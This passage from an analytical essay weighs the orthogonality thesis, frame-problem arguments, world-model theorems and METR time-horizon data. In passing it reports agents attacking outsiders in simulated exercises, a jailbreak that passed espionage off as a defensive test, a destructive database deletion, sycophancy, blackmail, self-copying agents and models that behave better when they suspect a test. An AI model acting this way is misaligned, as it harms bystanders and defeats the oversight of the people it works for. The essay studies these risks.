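Häggström sets out what would guarantee this. There would have to be an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent system would have to be able to learn it, and learning it would have to compel the system to act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Our safety would also depend on the true morality not calling for our extinction. Suppose someone gives the first of these four conditions a 70% chance, and each of the others a 70% chance if the ones before it hold. The chance that all four hold is then

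0.7⁴ ≈ 24%.

These figures are only an illustration, but a person can be fairly confident of each condition and still doubt that they all hold together. The condition about extinction is also a substantive one. If the true morality required maximizing pleasure, a machine that obeyed it might turn all available matter, including us, into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested a compromise in which nearly all of the reachable universe would go to this purpose and people would keep the Milky Way. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments for regarding human extinction as the ethically best outcome, though they don't advocate it.

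Bostrom argues that orthogonality could hold even if moral truths existed and motivated everyone who fully grasped them, because a system might plan superbly yet lack the ability to grasp them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on any future Tuesday. The man would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain next Wednesday. Parfit considers this irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning around it, for example by scheduling all his operations for Tuesdays.

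A machine like this man would have the functional understanding it needs for planning but very little reflective understanding. Müller and Cannon give a reason to doubt that such a machine could be capable enough to threaten humanity, but they don't show that this is impossible. The planning objection is that it is impossible, so when "understanding" means reflective understanding, the objection needs a stronger argument than theirs.

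### The objection from misread instructions

People often describe the paperclip machine as following a badly worded order. Critics object that such a capable machine would have enough functional understanding to know what the order meant. In Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker calls such stories "self-refuting" because they require a machine brilliant enough to rewire brains but so stupid that it causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings, such as flooding a town when asked to maintain the water level behind a dam. Pinker holds that intelligence includes interpreting what a speaker intends and balancing conflicting goals. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly finds it odd that people imagine a machine that surpasses us at every mental task but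 has no common sense.

A machine able to outwit a whole society would probably understand what people meant, as Pinker and Mitchell argue, but a system can understand an instruction perfectly without pursuing what its author intended. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* attributes this reply to Yudkowsky, using the example of a machine that has the goal of making people happy and puts them all on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in pleasure. The machine would know that its programmers never wanted this and now saw the goal as a mistake, but it would go ahead because they hadn't programmed it to want what they wanted. Similarly, a tax lawyer who exploits a loophole may know better than anyone what the legislature was trying to do.

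Pinker's own article supports this reply. He writes that "being smart is not the same as wanting something" and concludes that an intelligent machine would not necessarily want power. By the same reasoning, it would not necessarily want to do what we meant it to do.

A system's goal can also go wrong when there is no instruction for it to misread. Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalized collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backwards. A more intelligent Roomba might have understood what he wanted, but this would not have changed what it was rewarded for.

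The reply that a machine could know but not care became popular when people expected programmers to write a machine's goals by hand. They would do this while the machine was still too simple to understand them, so they couldn't rely on its later intelligence to correct their mistakes. This part of the case is weaker for language models, which learn a great deal about what people mean before their developers train them to be helpful, so the developers can refer to ideas the models already have. However, a model can still act against what it knows, as did the models that attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people.

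Mitchell's deeper objection is that human intelligence is closely tied to goals, values, a sense of self and a social environment. She sees nothing in psychology or neuroscience to suggest that a pure intelligence could exist without them, and she expects that a generally intelligent machine would have to develop its goals through something like an upbringing. This is reasonable evidence that developers couldn't simply type a goal into a superintelligent machine. It is weaker evidence about which goals are possible, since it comes from a single species with a shared evolutionary history. It's also not very reassuring, because the same difficulty would make it hard for developers to give the machine a good goal.

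### The frame problem

Mitchell's evidence comes from human minds, but Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that any intelligent system that deals with the real world needs values. He bases this on the frame problem, the question of how a system can tell what is relevant without first checking everything.

Checking everything is impossible even in a game. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, which gives

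30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸

sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. An answer of 500 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could take 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Outside games and texts, there is no limit at all to what could happen next. A system must therefore ignore nearly every possibility without examining it, and Heylighen thinks that values make this possible. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry that might be poisonous, although the animal knows no chemistry.

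Heylighen argues that language models acquire such a filter from human writing. They continue a text with words that are plausible in its context, and since authors mostly write what their readers find morally acceptable, ethical continuations are more plausible than unethical ones. A model will almost certainly complete "Killing innocent people is" with a word like "wrong". If someone asks it to design a paperclip factory, it won't suggest human flesh as a raw material, because that isn't a plausible continuation. He puts the probability at zero. He concludes that orthogonality doesn't apply to language models, because they learn knowledge and values together.

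Heylighen argues that if developers stripped out these values to make a single-minded maximizer, the frame problem would return and paralyze it. To eliminate every obstacle to making paperclips, the machine would have to consider an endless list of them, including hurricanes, rust, termites and nesting birds, and then all the ways its countermeasures might interfere with each other.

The frame problem shows that a capable system needs some way of recognizing what is relevant. Heylighen defines a value as any systematic preference, so by his definition such a system has values, but they need not be ethical ones. Chess programs can beat the best human players without examining 10⁸⁸ sequences, because they can estimate which positions are promising. Those estimates are values in Heylighen's sense, and they include no concern for the opponent.

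A system also wouldn't have to anticipate every obstacle to be dangerous. Conquerors have taken over countries without foreseeing everything that might go wrong. The frame problem may even make some instrumental goals more attractive. People who can't predict which emergency they will face save money, because money helps in most of them. A system that couldn't foresee its difficulties would have a similar reason to acquire resources and keep its options open. It might still fail, but we can't count on that just because it can't plan perfectly.

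### Do language models favor ethical continuations?

Heylighen's premise about language models is partly right. Ordinary models refuse many harmful requests and can usually identify which actions are wrong. But by his own account, their ethical behavior depends on context. Human writing includes crime novels, histories of coups and manuals for breaking into computers, and in some contexts the most plausible next step is harmful. The attackers who used Claude Code for espionage exploited this dependence on context by telling it the work was a defensive test.

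Chatbots have also encouraged some users' violent thoughts, which is further evidence against the premise. Heylighen accepts that training models to satisfy users can make them flatter people and confirm their delusions. This is a problem for his argument because he also relies on that training to strengthen the models' good values.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from agents in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated exercises, where Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra often tried to attack outsiders. Both models would almost certainly complete a sentence about harming strangers in the approved way. But this is poor evidence of what they would do halfway through a difficult job, because completing a sentence about an action is a different task from choosing whether to take it.

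Later training probably explains part of this difference. After a model has learned from human texts, its developers reward it for completing tasks, which reinforces whatever behavior led to success, whether or not a human author would have approved. When Anthropic gave a half-trained version of Mythos 5 practice at accepting failure, the model's reasoning became less biased towards carrying on. An agent's values therefore depend on both the texts it learned from and the tasks it was trained on.

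Some newer models almost never attempted such attacks. They fit Heylighen's premise better, unless they avoided attacks only because the situation looked like a test. Either way, the contrast with Mythos 5 suggests that learning from human writing doesn't determine how a model will act.

Heylighen warns that users can trick models into ignoring their training, and that a model trying to save someone's job might look for compromising information about the boss and use it as blackmail. He says developers can train models to refuse such obvious wrongs. But this training would hardly be necessary if unethical steps were as improbable as his paperclip example implies.

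Heylighen is most worried about agents that can copy themselves. If the copies varied, the ones that spread best would become more common, whether or not they were useful to people. The agents could evolve their own values and compete with people for electricity. Heylighen compares such an agent to an intelligent, adaptive computer virus. Selection could produce this threat even if no developer had given the agents a dangerous goal and no agent ever questioned its goals.

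## World models as a condition for long plans

The planning objection looks strongest when "understanding" means functional understanding. To carry out a long plan, even a system that never questions its goals seems to need to predict what its actions will do. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that an agent can behave intelligently just by perceiving and reacting, without any internal representation of its surroundings.

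Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) settle part of this dispute in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of many-step goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. By "world model" they mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that people also use the term for video generators, simulators and even systems that only choose actions.

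### States, goals and the failure rate

The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. If the agent takes a particular action in a particular state, the environment moves to some other state with a fixed probability *P*. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other through some series of actions.

A goal is a sequence of steps. Each step requires the agent to reach some state or take some action, either now, at the next moment or eventually. The number of steps is the goal's depth, *n*. A goal can also offer alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot can either carry out a series of repairs on a broken machine, each of which must work, or find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely the repairs are to succeed, so an observer can use a competent robot's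 choice to infer something about what it has learned.

The agent can fall short of the best possible agent by an amount set by its failure rate, δ. For every goal of up to *n* steps, it must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ)*q*, where *q* is the best possible agent's probability of success. With δ = 0.1, for example, if the best possible agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The theorem applies to any agent that meets this condition, however it was designed or trained.

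### How choices reveal predictions

Suppose a robot calls an elevator by pressing a button that works with probability *P*. An experimenter who wants to know what the robot has learned about the button can give it a goal with two alternatives:

- Flash a green light, then press the button on 25 occasions and have it work at most *k* times.
- Flash a red light, then press the button on 25 occasions and have it work more than *k* times.

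The robot can't influence the button, so its best choice is to flash the light for the likelier outcome. If *k* is 0 and the button usually works, a competent robot flashes red. As the experimenter raises *k*, the robot eventually switches to green. If it switches at *k* = 15, its behavior fits a button that works about 15 times in 25, or 60% of the time. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the experimenter can extract a complete world model without looking inside the robot.

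A robot with a failure rate above zero may choose the wrong light when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, which shifts the switching point. More presses make this matter less. Each press takes two steps, one for pressing the button and one for the result, and the light takes one more, so 25 presses make a goal of depth 51. Richens and colleagues prove that an estimate obtained in this way differs from the true *P* by at most

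√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The table gives this limit for a few cases.

| Probability *P* | Failure rate δ | Depth *n* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 501 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 51 | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 501 | 0.007 |

An agent that can handle longer goals must have a more accurate world model, even if it usually fails. With δ = 0.9, an agent may succeed only a tenth as often as the best possible agent. If it does that well on every goal of up to 501 steps, its behavior must still encode the probability of a 50-50 event to within 0.1.

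### Rare events that an agent need not have learned

For an event with a 1% chance, the largest possible error at 51 steps is 0.02, twice the event's probability. A capable agent could therefore behave as if the event were impossible without contradicting the theorem.

Suppose the elevator jams on 1% of presses. The chance of no jams in 25 presses is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%, so the right choice is to bet on no jams. A robot that considers jams impossible makes the same bet as one that knows the exact risk. A jam becomes more likely than not only at 69 presses, or at about 69,000 if the chance per press is one in 100,000. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with short horizons or imperfect records need only a sparse model that covers the common outcomes.

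This is a problem when a rare mistake causes a very large loss. An agent that weighs the effort of checking against the expected loss will never check for a mistake that its model treats as impossible, however large the loss would be. Its record may be excellent until it makes that mistake.

To be competent, an agent must learn about some rare events. Suppose a goal takes 25 steps, each with a 1% chance of an accident that ruins the goal, and a safer route would avoid all of these accidents. An agent that ignored the risk would succeed only 78% of the time, which is too seldom for a failure rate of 10%. But the agent only has to learn about events that spoil its own goals. The theorem is about an agent that is competent at every goal, including keeping a stranger's data safe. A real agent is competent mainly at the kinds of goals its developers rewarded, and an event that harms only a bystander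 may not spoil any of those.

The theorem doesn't cover irreversible events. It assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, and the proof depends on this because the robot has to return to the button again and again. The same method can't show what an agent has learned about an event that can happen only once. Catastrophes are very hard or impossible to reverse, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a capable agent can predict them. Such an agent might cause a catastrophe it hadn't foreseen, or try to cause one and fail because its model was wrong.

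### Agents that seek only immediate results

Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action need no world model, even if they always make the best possible choice.

An agent like this has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is to work. A commuter who takes the bus because it is more punctual than the train makes the right choice whether the bus is on time on 95% of days or 30%, as long as the train is on time less often. Someone who watched only her choices couldn't tell which figure was correct. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions are equally good, so every choice is optimal whatever the probabilities are.

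This supports the sufficiency claim for harm that takes only one step. An agent can be very good at picking the command that gets an immediate result without having learned how often that command does something else. A single command deleted PocketOS's database. The theorem implies only that agents with short-term goals can succeed without world models, not that they lack them.

### A small experiment and a 2026 extension

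To test their method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering, then used a simplified version of the method to estimate the environment's probabilities from the agents' choices. With goals of up to about 50 steps, the average error was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most.

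At every level of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The method still worked because they did well on average, which is encouraging, since real agents are erratic too. However, the researchers had built these agents to plan with an explicit model. The experiment shows that the method can recover an existing model, but it doesn't test whether agents without a built-in model develop one.

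The original theorem allows for chance in the environment, but it requires an agent that sees everything relevant and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both requirements. An agent that acts partly at random must still contain a world model, provided its failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because a robot that tossed a coin to choose between the green and red lights would do at least half as well as the best possible robot, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker. For an even chance, a failure rate of 10% and 51 steps, the largest possible error rises from 0.11 to about 0.19.

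Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be less general than the original theorem required. An agent that doesn't act at random only needs to be competent at goals that offer a choice between two sequences of steps.

The result for partly hidden environments is stranger, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the test goals require almost no navigation. After choosing a light, the agent can wander at random until it has pressed the button often enough, and it may achieve the goal without knowing it. It only has to know beforehand which outcome is more likely. The result could fail if the goals were about what the agent can observe, because an agent in a world where everything looks alike could then perform perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities. It might also fail if slowness counted against the agent. The extension is therefore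 less reassuring about real agents than its title suggests, because most of them see only part of their environment and have to work reasonably fast.

### What the theorem implies about understanding

If "understanding" means functional understanding, the theorem supports the planning objection's premise about long plans, at least for systems that can follow many different plans.

If broad competence at long tasks requires an accurate world model, then an agent that shows such competence has one, and we could not feel safe on the grounds that it lacks functional understanding. The objection that AI systems lack understanding would then rule out catastrophes only by agents that are bad at long tasks, and we could identify those agents by observing their failures on such tasks.

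A skeptic could reply that a model in this sense is just information, not understanding. Ned Block's huge table of inputs and outputs could pass all the tests in the proof if it listed the right light for each one. This is a fair point about the proof, which needs only about *n* test goals for each probability, but it is less convincing about an agent that is competent at goals in general. Even an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 100 state-action combinations, so a single step could aim for any of 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) sets of combinations, too many for any physical table to list. An agent that does well on nearly any of them must be working out its answers from something much more compact, and the obvious candidate is a model of how the environment behaves. Such competence is therefore good evidence of functional understanding.

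Richens and colleagues note that they have proved only that the agent's behavior encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or knows its environment in any deeper sense. The difference matters in practice, as Claude Mythos 5 showed when it attacked targets it could identify as real. The theorem also doesn't cover the other two kinds of understanding, since it doesn't deal with experience and its agent receives goals from outside that it cannot question.

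The theorem also doesn't apply to narrow systems. A player piano produces thousands of notes in the right order without any model of music, and a system that could carry out one particular long plan might likewise have memorized it. A memorized plan fails at the first obstacle it doesn't provide for, so this exception is of little use to a system whose plan meets resistance. But nearly all real systems are somewhere between a player piano and an agent that can achieve every goal, and the theorem doesn't establish how good their models must be.

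The theorem also assumes that probabilities never change, which is another reason for caution, since people who discover a hostile agent start to behave differently. Richens and colleagues conclude that broad competence in the real world must be extremely hard to achieve, because it is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of it.

### A map with impossible streets

Experiments can show how good a network's learned world model is. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. Each ride had a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north" or "east". One network, trained only on shortest routes, gave valid directions 99% of the time on journeys it had never seen, and 97% of its routes were the shortest possible.

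The researchers then tested whether the network had a consistent map. Two routes that lead to the same corner leave a driver with the same options for reaching a given destination, but the network usually failed to treat such routes alike. The maps the researchers reconstructed from their networks' directions included streets with physically impossible orientations and streets that would have needed flyovers.

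This mattered when routes included detours. When the researchers gave each move a 1% chance of being replaced by a random legal one, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. At a 10% chance, it fell below 10%. The training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so a 1% chance at each move would affect roughly a third of routes. About that share failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

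A network trained on random routes did much better, and 97% of its routes were valid even when half of its moves were detours. It may have learned more because random routes approach places from directions that the best routes never do. But the network was also larger and had far more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of varied routes.

The taxi result doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which guarantees nothing about goals with only one step. In their terms, driving to a single destination is such a goal, no matter how many turns it takes. Long-range competence in their sense means handling many sub-goals in order. In a street grid, a turn either leads to a given corner or doesn't, so *P* is always 0 or 1 and the largest error the theorem allows is zero. An agent that met the theorem's conditions for goals of even a few steps would therefore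 have the map exactly right.

*Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a different training method produces better maps. Networks that learn to predict several tokens ahead are more likely to treat routes with the same future alike, but they can also invent shortcuts. For example, a network that sees only the routes A–C–E and B–D–E may come to treat a step from A to D as possible, because C and D both lead to E. A plan with that step would end in the right place but could not be carried out. Zhong and colleagues reduced the problem by also training the network's predictions of its later internal states to match the states it actually went through. On the Manhattan data, the network then produced legal routes more often and was less sensitive to disturbances.

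### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, found a similar gap in physics. They trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they gave it some examples of the gravitational force on a planet and had it predict the rest. According to Newton, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

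*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*².

The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described the network's predictions. It found a different formula for each sample of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. A simple method with access to the true positions, speeds and masses recovered Newton's law, so the examples contained enough information.

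The same study weakens the evidence from Othello. When a network trained on the game had to fill in the board, it often got some squares wrong but still had the right set of legal moves. It had apparently learned only as much about the board as it needed to choose legal moves. Training data also matters. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues forced Othello networks to continue from unexpected moves. A network trained on artificial games kept playing almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

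*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits largely to the network's design. The original network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues instead represented coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What the new network learned depended on how many past positions it received. When it received only the last two, its internal activity encoded the gravitational force almost perfectly. When it received the last 100, its activity encoded the size and shape of the planet's elliptical path, which is how Johannes Kepler described orbits before Newton explained them.

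The network that fitted ellipses made the more accurate long-range predictions. But an ellipse doesn't show what would happen if a rocket pushed the planet, and an agent's world model has to cover the effects of its own actions. A system can therefore be excellent at predicting what normally happens but unable to foresee the result of an unusual action, which is a reason not to infer too much about an agent from how well it predicts ordinary events.

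### Language models that predict what their actions will do

These networks were all small and learned only about streets, board games or orbits, whereas language models learn from descriptions of almost everything people do. Zhu points out that these texts describe both actions and their consequences, so training on them can teach a model how to act and what is likely to follow.

Vafa and colleagues tested three language models from 2025 on their orbit problem. They gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 450 positions of a planet and the force at 10 of them, and asked the models to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, the researchers didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, and newer models are much more capable, so the result is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

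Tests in which language models predict the effects of actions are more relevant. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), models that operate computers can identify the result of a single action fairly reliably but are much worse at planning a whole procedure. In earlier tests with text games, even strong models struggled with arithmetic and with changes that the environment made by itself. The survey concludes that language models are unreliable simulators of the world when they are given only a prompt.

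Developers can also train models specifically to predict what will happen next, as *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) does. The trained model learned to predict the meaning of the next state rather than its exact wording. When the next event was a user's reply, the model considered several possible replies before predicting one. Considering several replies is closer to the theorem's kind of world model, which consists of probabilities, than making a single guess.

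A good world model doesn't help an agent that ignores it when choosing what to do. *WMLLM* (2026) observes that most existing methods use a model's predictions to aid planning or evaluation, but don't let them directly constrain the agent's actions. Its own method makes the agent predict the consequences of a proposed solution before trying it, and penalizes prediction errors during training. This addresses the gap Richens and colleagues left between encoding a model and using it. However, an agent could still learn to predict the consequences for its task while overlooking those for anyone else.

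Real environments are also often too large to describe in a model's input. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) warns that a description prepared in advance may leave out the evidence that determines what an action will do. A model with excellent general knowledge of databases can still mispredict what a command will do if nobody has told it which database the command will reach.

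Agents can partly make up for inaccurate predictions by observing their environment, as Brooks argued. Listing the contents of a folder is easier and more reliable than predicting them, and an agent that checks the result of every step doesn't have to foresee fifty steps exactly. But checking afterwards helps only if the agent can still correct the mistake. Before it deletes data, sends money or does something that will alert an opponent, it has to find out or predict what will happen. Errors in its world model do the most damage at these steps.

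## Whether AI agents stay coherent over long tasks

An agent with a good world model can still fail at a long plan, because small chances of error add up over many steps. Yann LeCun turned this into a general argument against language models, and PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the version on his slides. A language model produces its answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and the errors are independent, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

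(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

The same formula applies to an agent whose plan has *n* steps that must all go right. If each step is 99% reliable, a 100-step plan succeeds only 37% of the time, and a 1,000-step plan almost never does. If each step is 99.9% reliable, the 100-step plan succeeds 90% of the time and the 1,000-step plan 37%.

The formula has no term for understanding. It supports the planning objection only if we also assume that an agent without understanding cannot notice and correct its mistakes.

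### Mistakes that an agent can repair

*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) accepts LeCun's algebra but questions his assumptions that errors are independent and that they can't be undone. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* gives a counterexample to the second assumption. A model that reasons in writing can reach a wrong answer and then correct it, so the chance of a wrong answer can fall as the text gets longer.

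Let *r* be the probability that an agent repairs a mistake before it ruins the plan. The chance of success is then

[1 − *e*(1 − *r*)]ⁿ.

If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps and corrects 90% of those mistakes, it completes a 100-step task 90% of the time, compared with 37% if it corrects none. Starting again can help just as much if the agent can test the finished result, because five independent attempts with a 37% chance each give it a 90% chance of at least one success. But when a step can't be undone, the agent can correct a mistake only by catching it before it acts.

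Errors also aren't independent, since one mistake can make later ones more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. Models received the plan and all the information they needed, so they only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. Their accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, partly because they made more mistakes when their input contained their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned before answering were much less prone to it.

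The same paper draws an optimistic conclusion from LeCun's formula. An agent that is 99% reliable per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that is 99.9% reliable has an even chance of completing 693. The agent can therefore complete tasks ten times as long with the same odds, after an improvement of less than one percentage point that would look negligible on a test of single steps.

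The 2025 dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* also concerned how well models carry out long tasks. The paper, by Apple researchers, reported that reasoning models failed completely at puzzles above a certain size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, where moving *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 32,767 for 15 disks. Critics replied that some answers were too long for the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The models tested are now far out of date.

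### How long a task models can complete

The best-known measurements of AI performance on long tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues there, proposed the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a human expert takes to complete it.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of task a model can complete. Professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. A model then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and the model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour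 task, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR is more interested in tasks like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried.

| Published | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
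| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

The later figures are much less precise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because METR had few tasks hard enough for it. By May 2026, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports the figure for GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. That doubling time is consistent with the increase from 50 minutes to a 40-hour week, which is 48-fold, or about five and a half doublings, over the 20 months between the two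 publications.

The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

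### Whether agents fail at a constant rate

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. This simple model, which is LeCun's formula with minutes instead of tokens, fitted METR's early data. The agent's time horizon *T* then works like a radioactive half-life. The agent completes half of the tasks of length *T*, a quarter of those twice as long, and an eighth of those three times as long.

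Ord gave up this view in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, describes a new analysis that let the failure rate change with the length of the task. The chance of completing a task of length *t* becomes

(½)ᵃ, where *a* = (*t*/*T*)ᵏ.

The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1. The estimate of *k* was below 1 for every model, typically about 0.6, and barely changed as models improved. For people it was about 0.37. The table shows what these values imply for three workers with the same time horizon.

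| Length of task | Constant failure rate (*k* = 1) | AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | Person (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of *T* | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| *T* | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times *T* | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

On very long tasks, agents therefore do much better than the argument from accumulating errors predicts, but worse than people with the same horizon. On short tasks, they do worse than the argument predicts. If an agent's horizon is 40 hours, a constant failure rate implies 99% reliability on tasks of up to 35 minutes, whereas a *k* of 0.6 lowers that limit to about 2 minutes. Ord warns that a different curve fits the data slightly better and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as this one. Nobody really knows how long a task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

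An agent's failure rate may fall because some tasks suit it and others don't, so that the long tasks it completes are mostly ones that suit it. The agent need not be getting more careful as it works. METR's results for GPT-5 support this explanation. If GPT-5 failed through random slips and had an even chance on each attempt at a task about as long as its horizon, all six attempts would turn out the same way for only about 3% of tasks. In fact, it always succeeded at around a third of the tasks and always failed at another third. Many of its failures must have come from something it lacked for a particular task, such as a technique it didn't know or a fact about the system it couldn't work out. Better functional understanding might have prevented those failures, but more retries wouldn't have helped.

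### Long proofs with a machine to check them

The clearest evidence that AI systems can reason correctly over many dependent steps comes from mathematics, where one wrong step can ruin a whole proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that many of the proofs also came in formal versions, in which a computer can check every step.

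Suppose a formal proof has 5,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99.9% of the time. By LeCun's formula, it would write a correct proof about once in 150 attempts. But a proof checker rejects a bad step and shows where it is, so the model can repair that step and continue. The finished proof is correct however many mistakes the model made along the way. Proofs produced this way refute the claim that a system which predicts one token at a time can't produce long, correct reasoning, but they don't show that it rarely makes mistakes, since the checker may have caught many.

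The release also included an example of errors accumulating. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. Human mathematicians make sign errors too, and colleagues may take years to find them.

Even a perfect proof checker establishes only that a conclusion follows from the assumptions as written. It doesn't establish whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended, or whether the theorem was worth proving. Similarly, a software test can confirm that a stolen password works, but not that the intrusion has gone unnoticed. An agent working secretly against people could reliably check some of its steps but not others. Someone who had become suspicious might even act as if nothing had happened.

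### Work that no program can score

In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI measured how well its agents do real work. The Rundown AI reports that when researchers delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% of them without help in March and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of this improvement may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

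On OpenAI's own work, agents therefore succeed half the time only at tasks of a few hours, compared with a working week on METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) estimates that, at 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful because they depend on Naam's own reconstruction of what METR would have measured. Still, there seems to be a large gap, and METR expected one. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it found that agents do worse on messier work.

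Agents' success rates also vary between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex programming tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model. A single time horizon therefore can't describe how agents perform on both kinds of technical work, even within one company.

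Faulty tasks may cause some of the shortfall. An employee can give an agent an impossible job, or leave out something that any colleague would know, and METR would normally remove such faults from a test. But faulty tasks don't explain the results on work that calls for judgment. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

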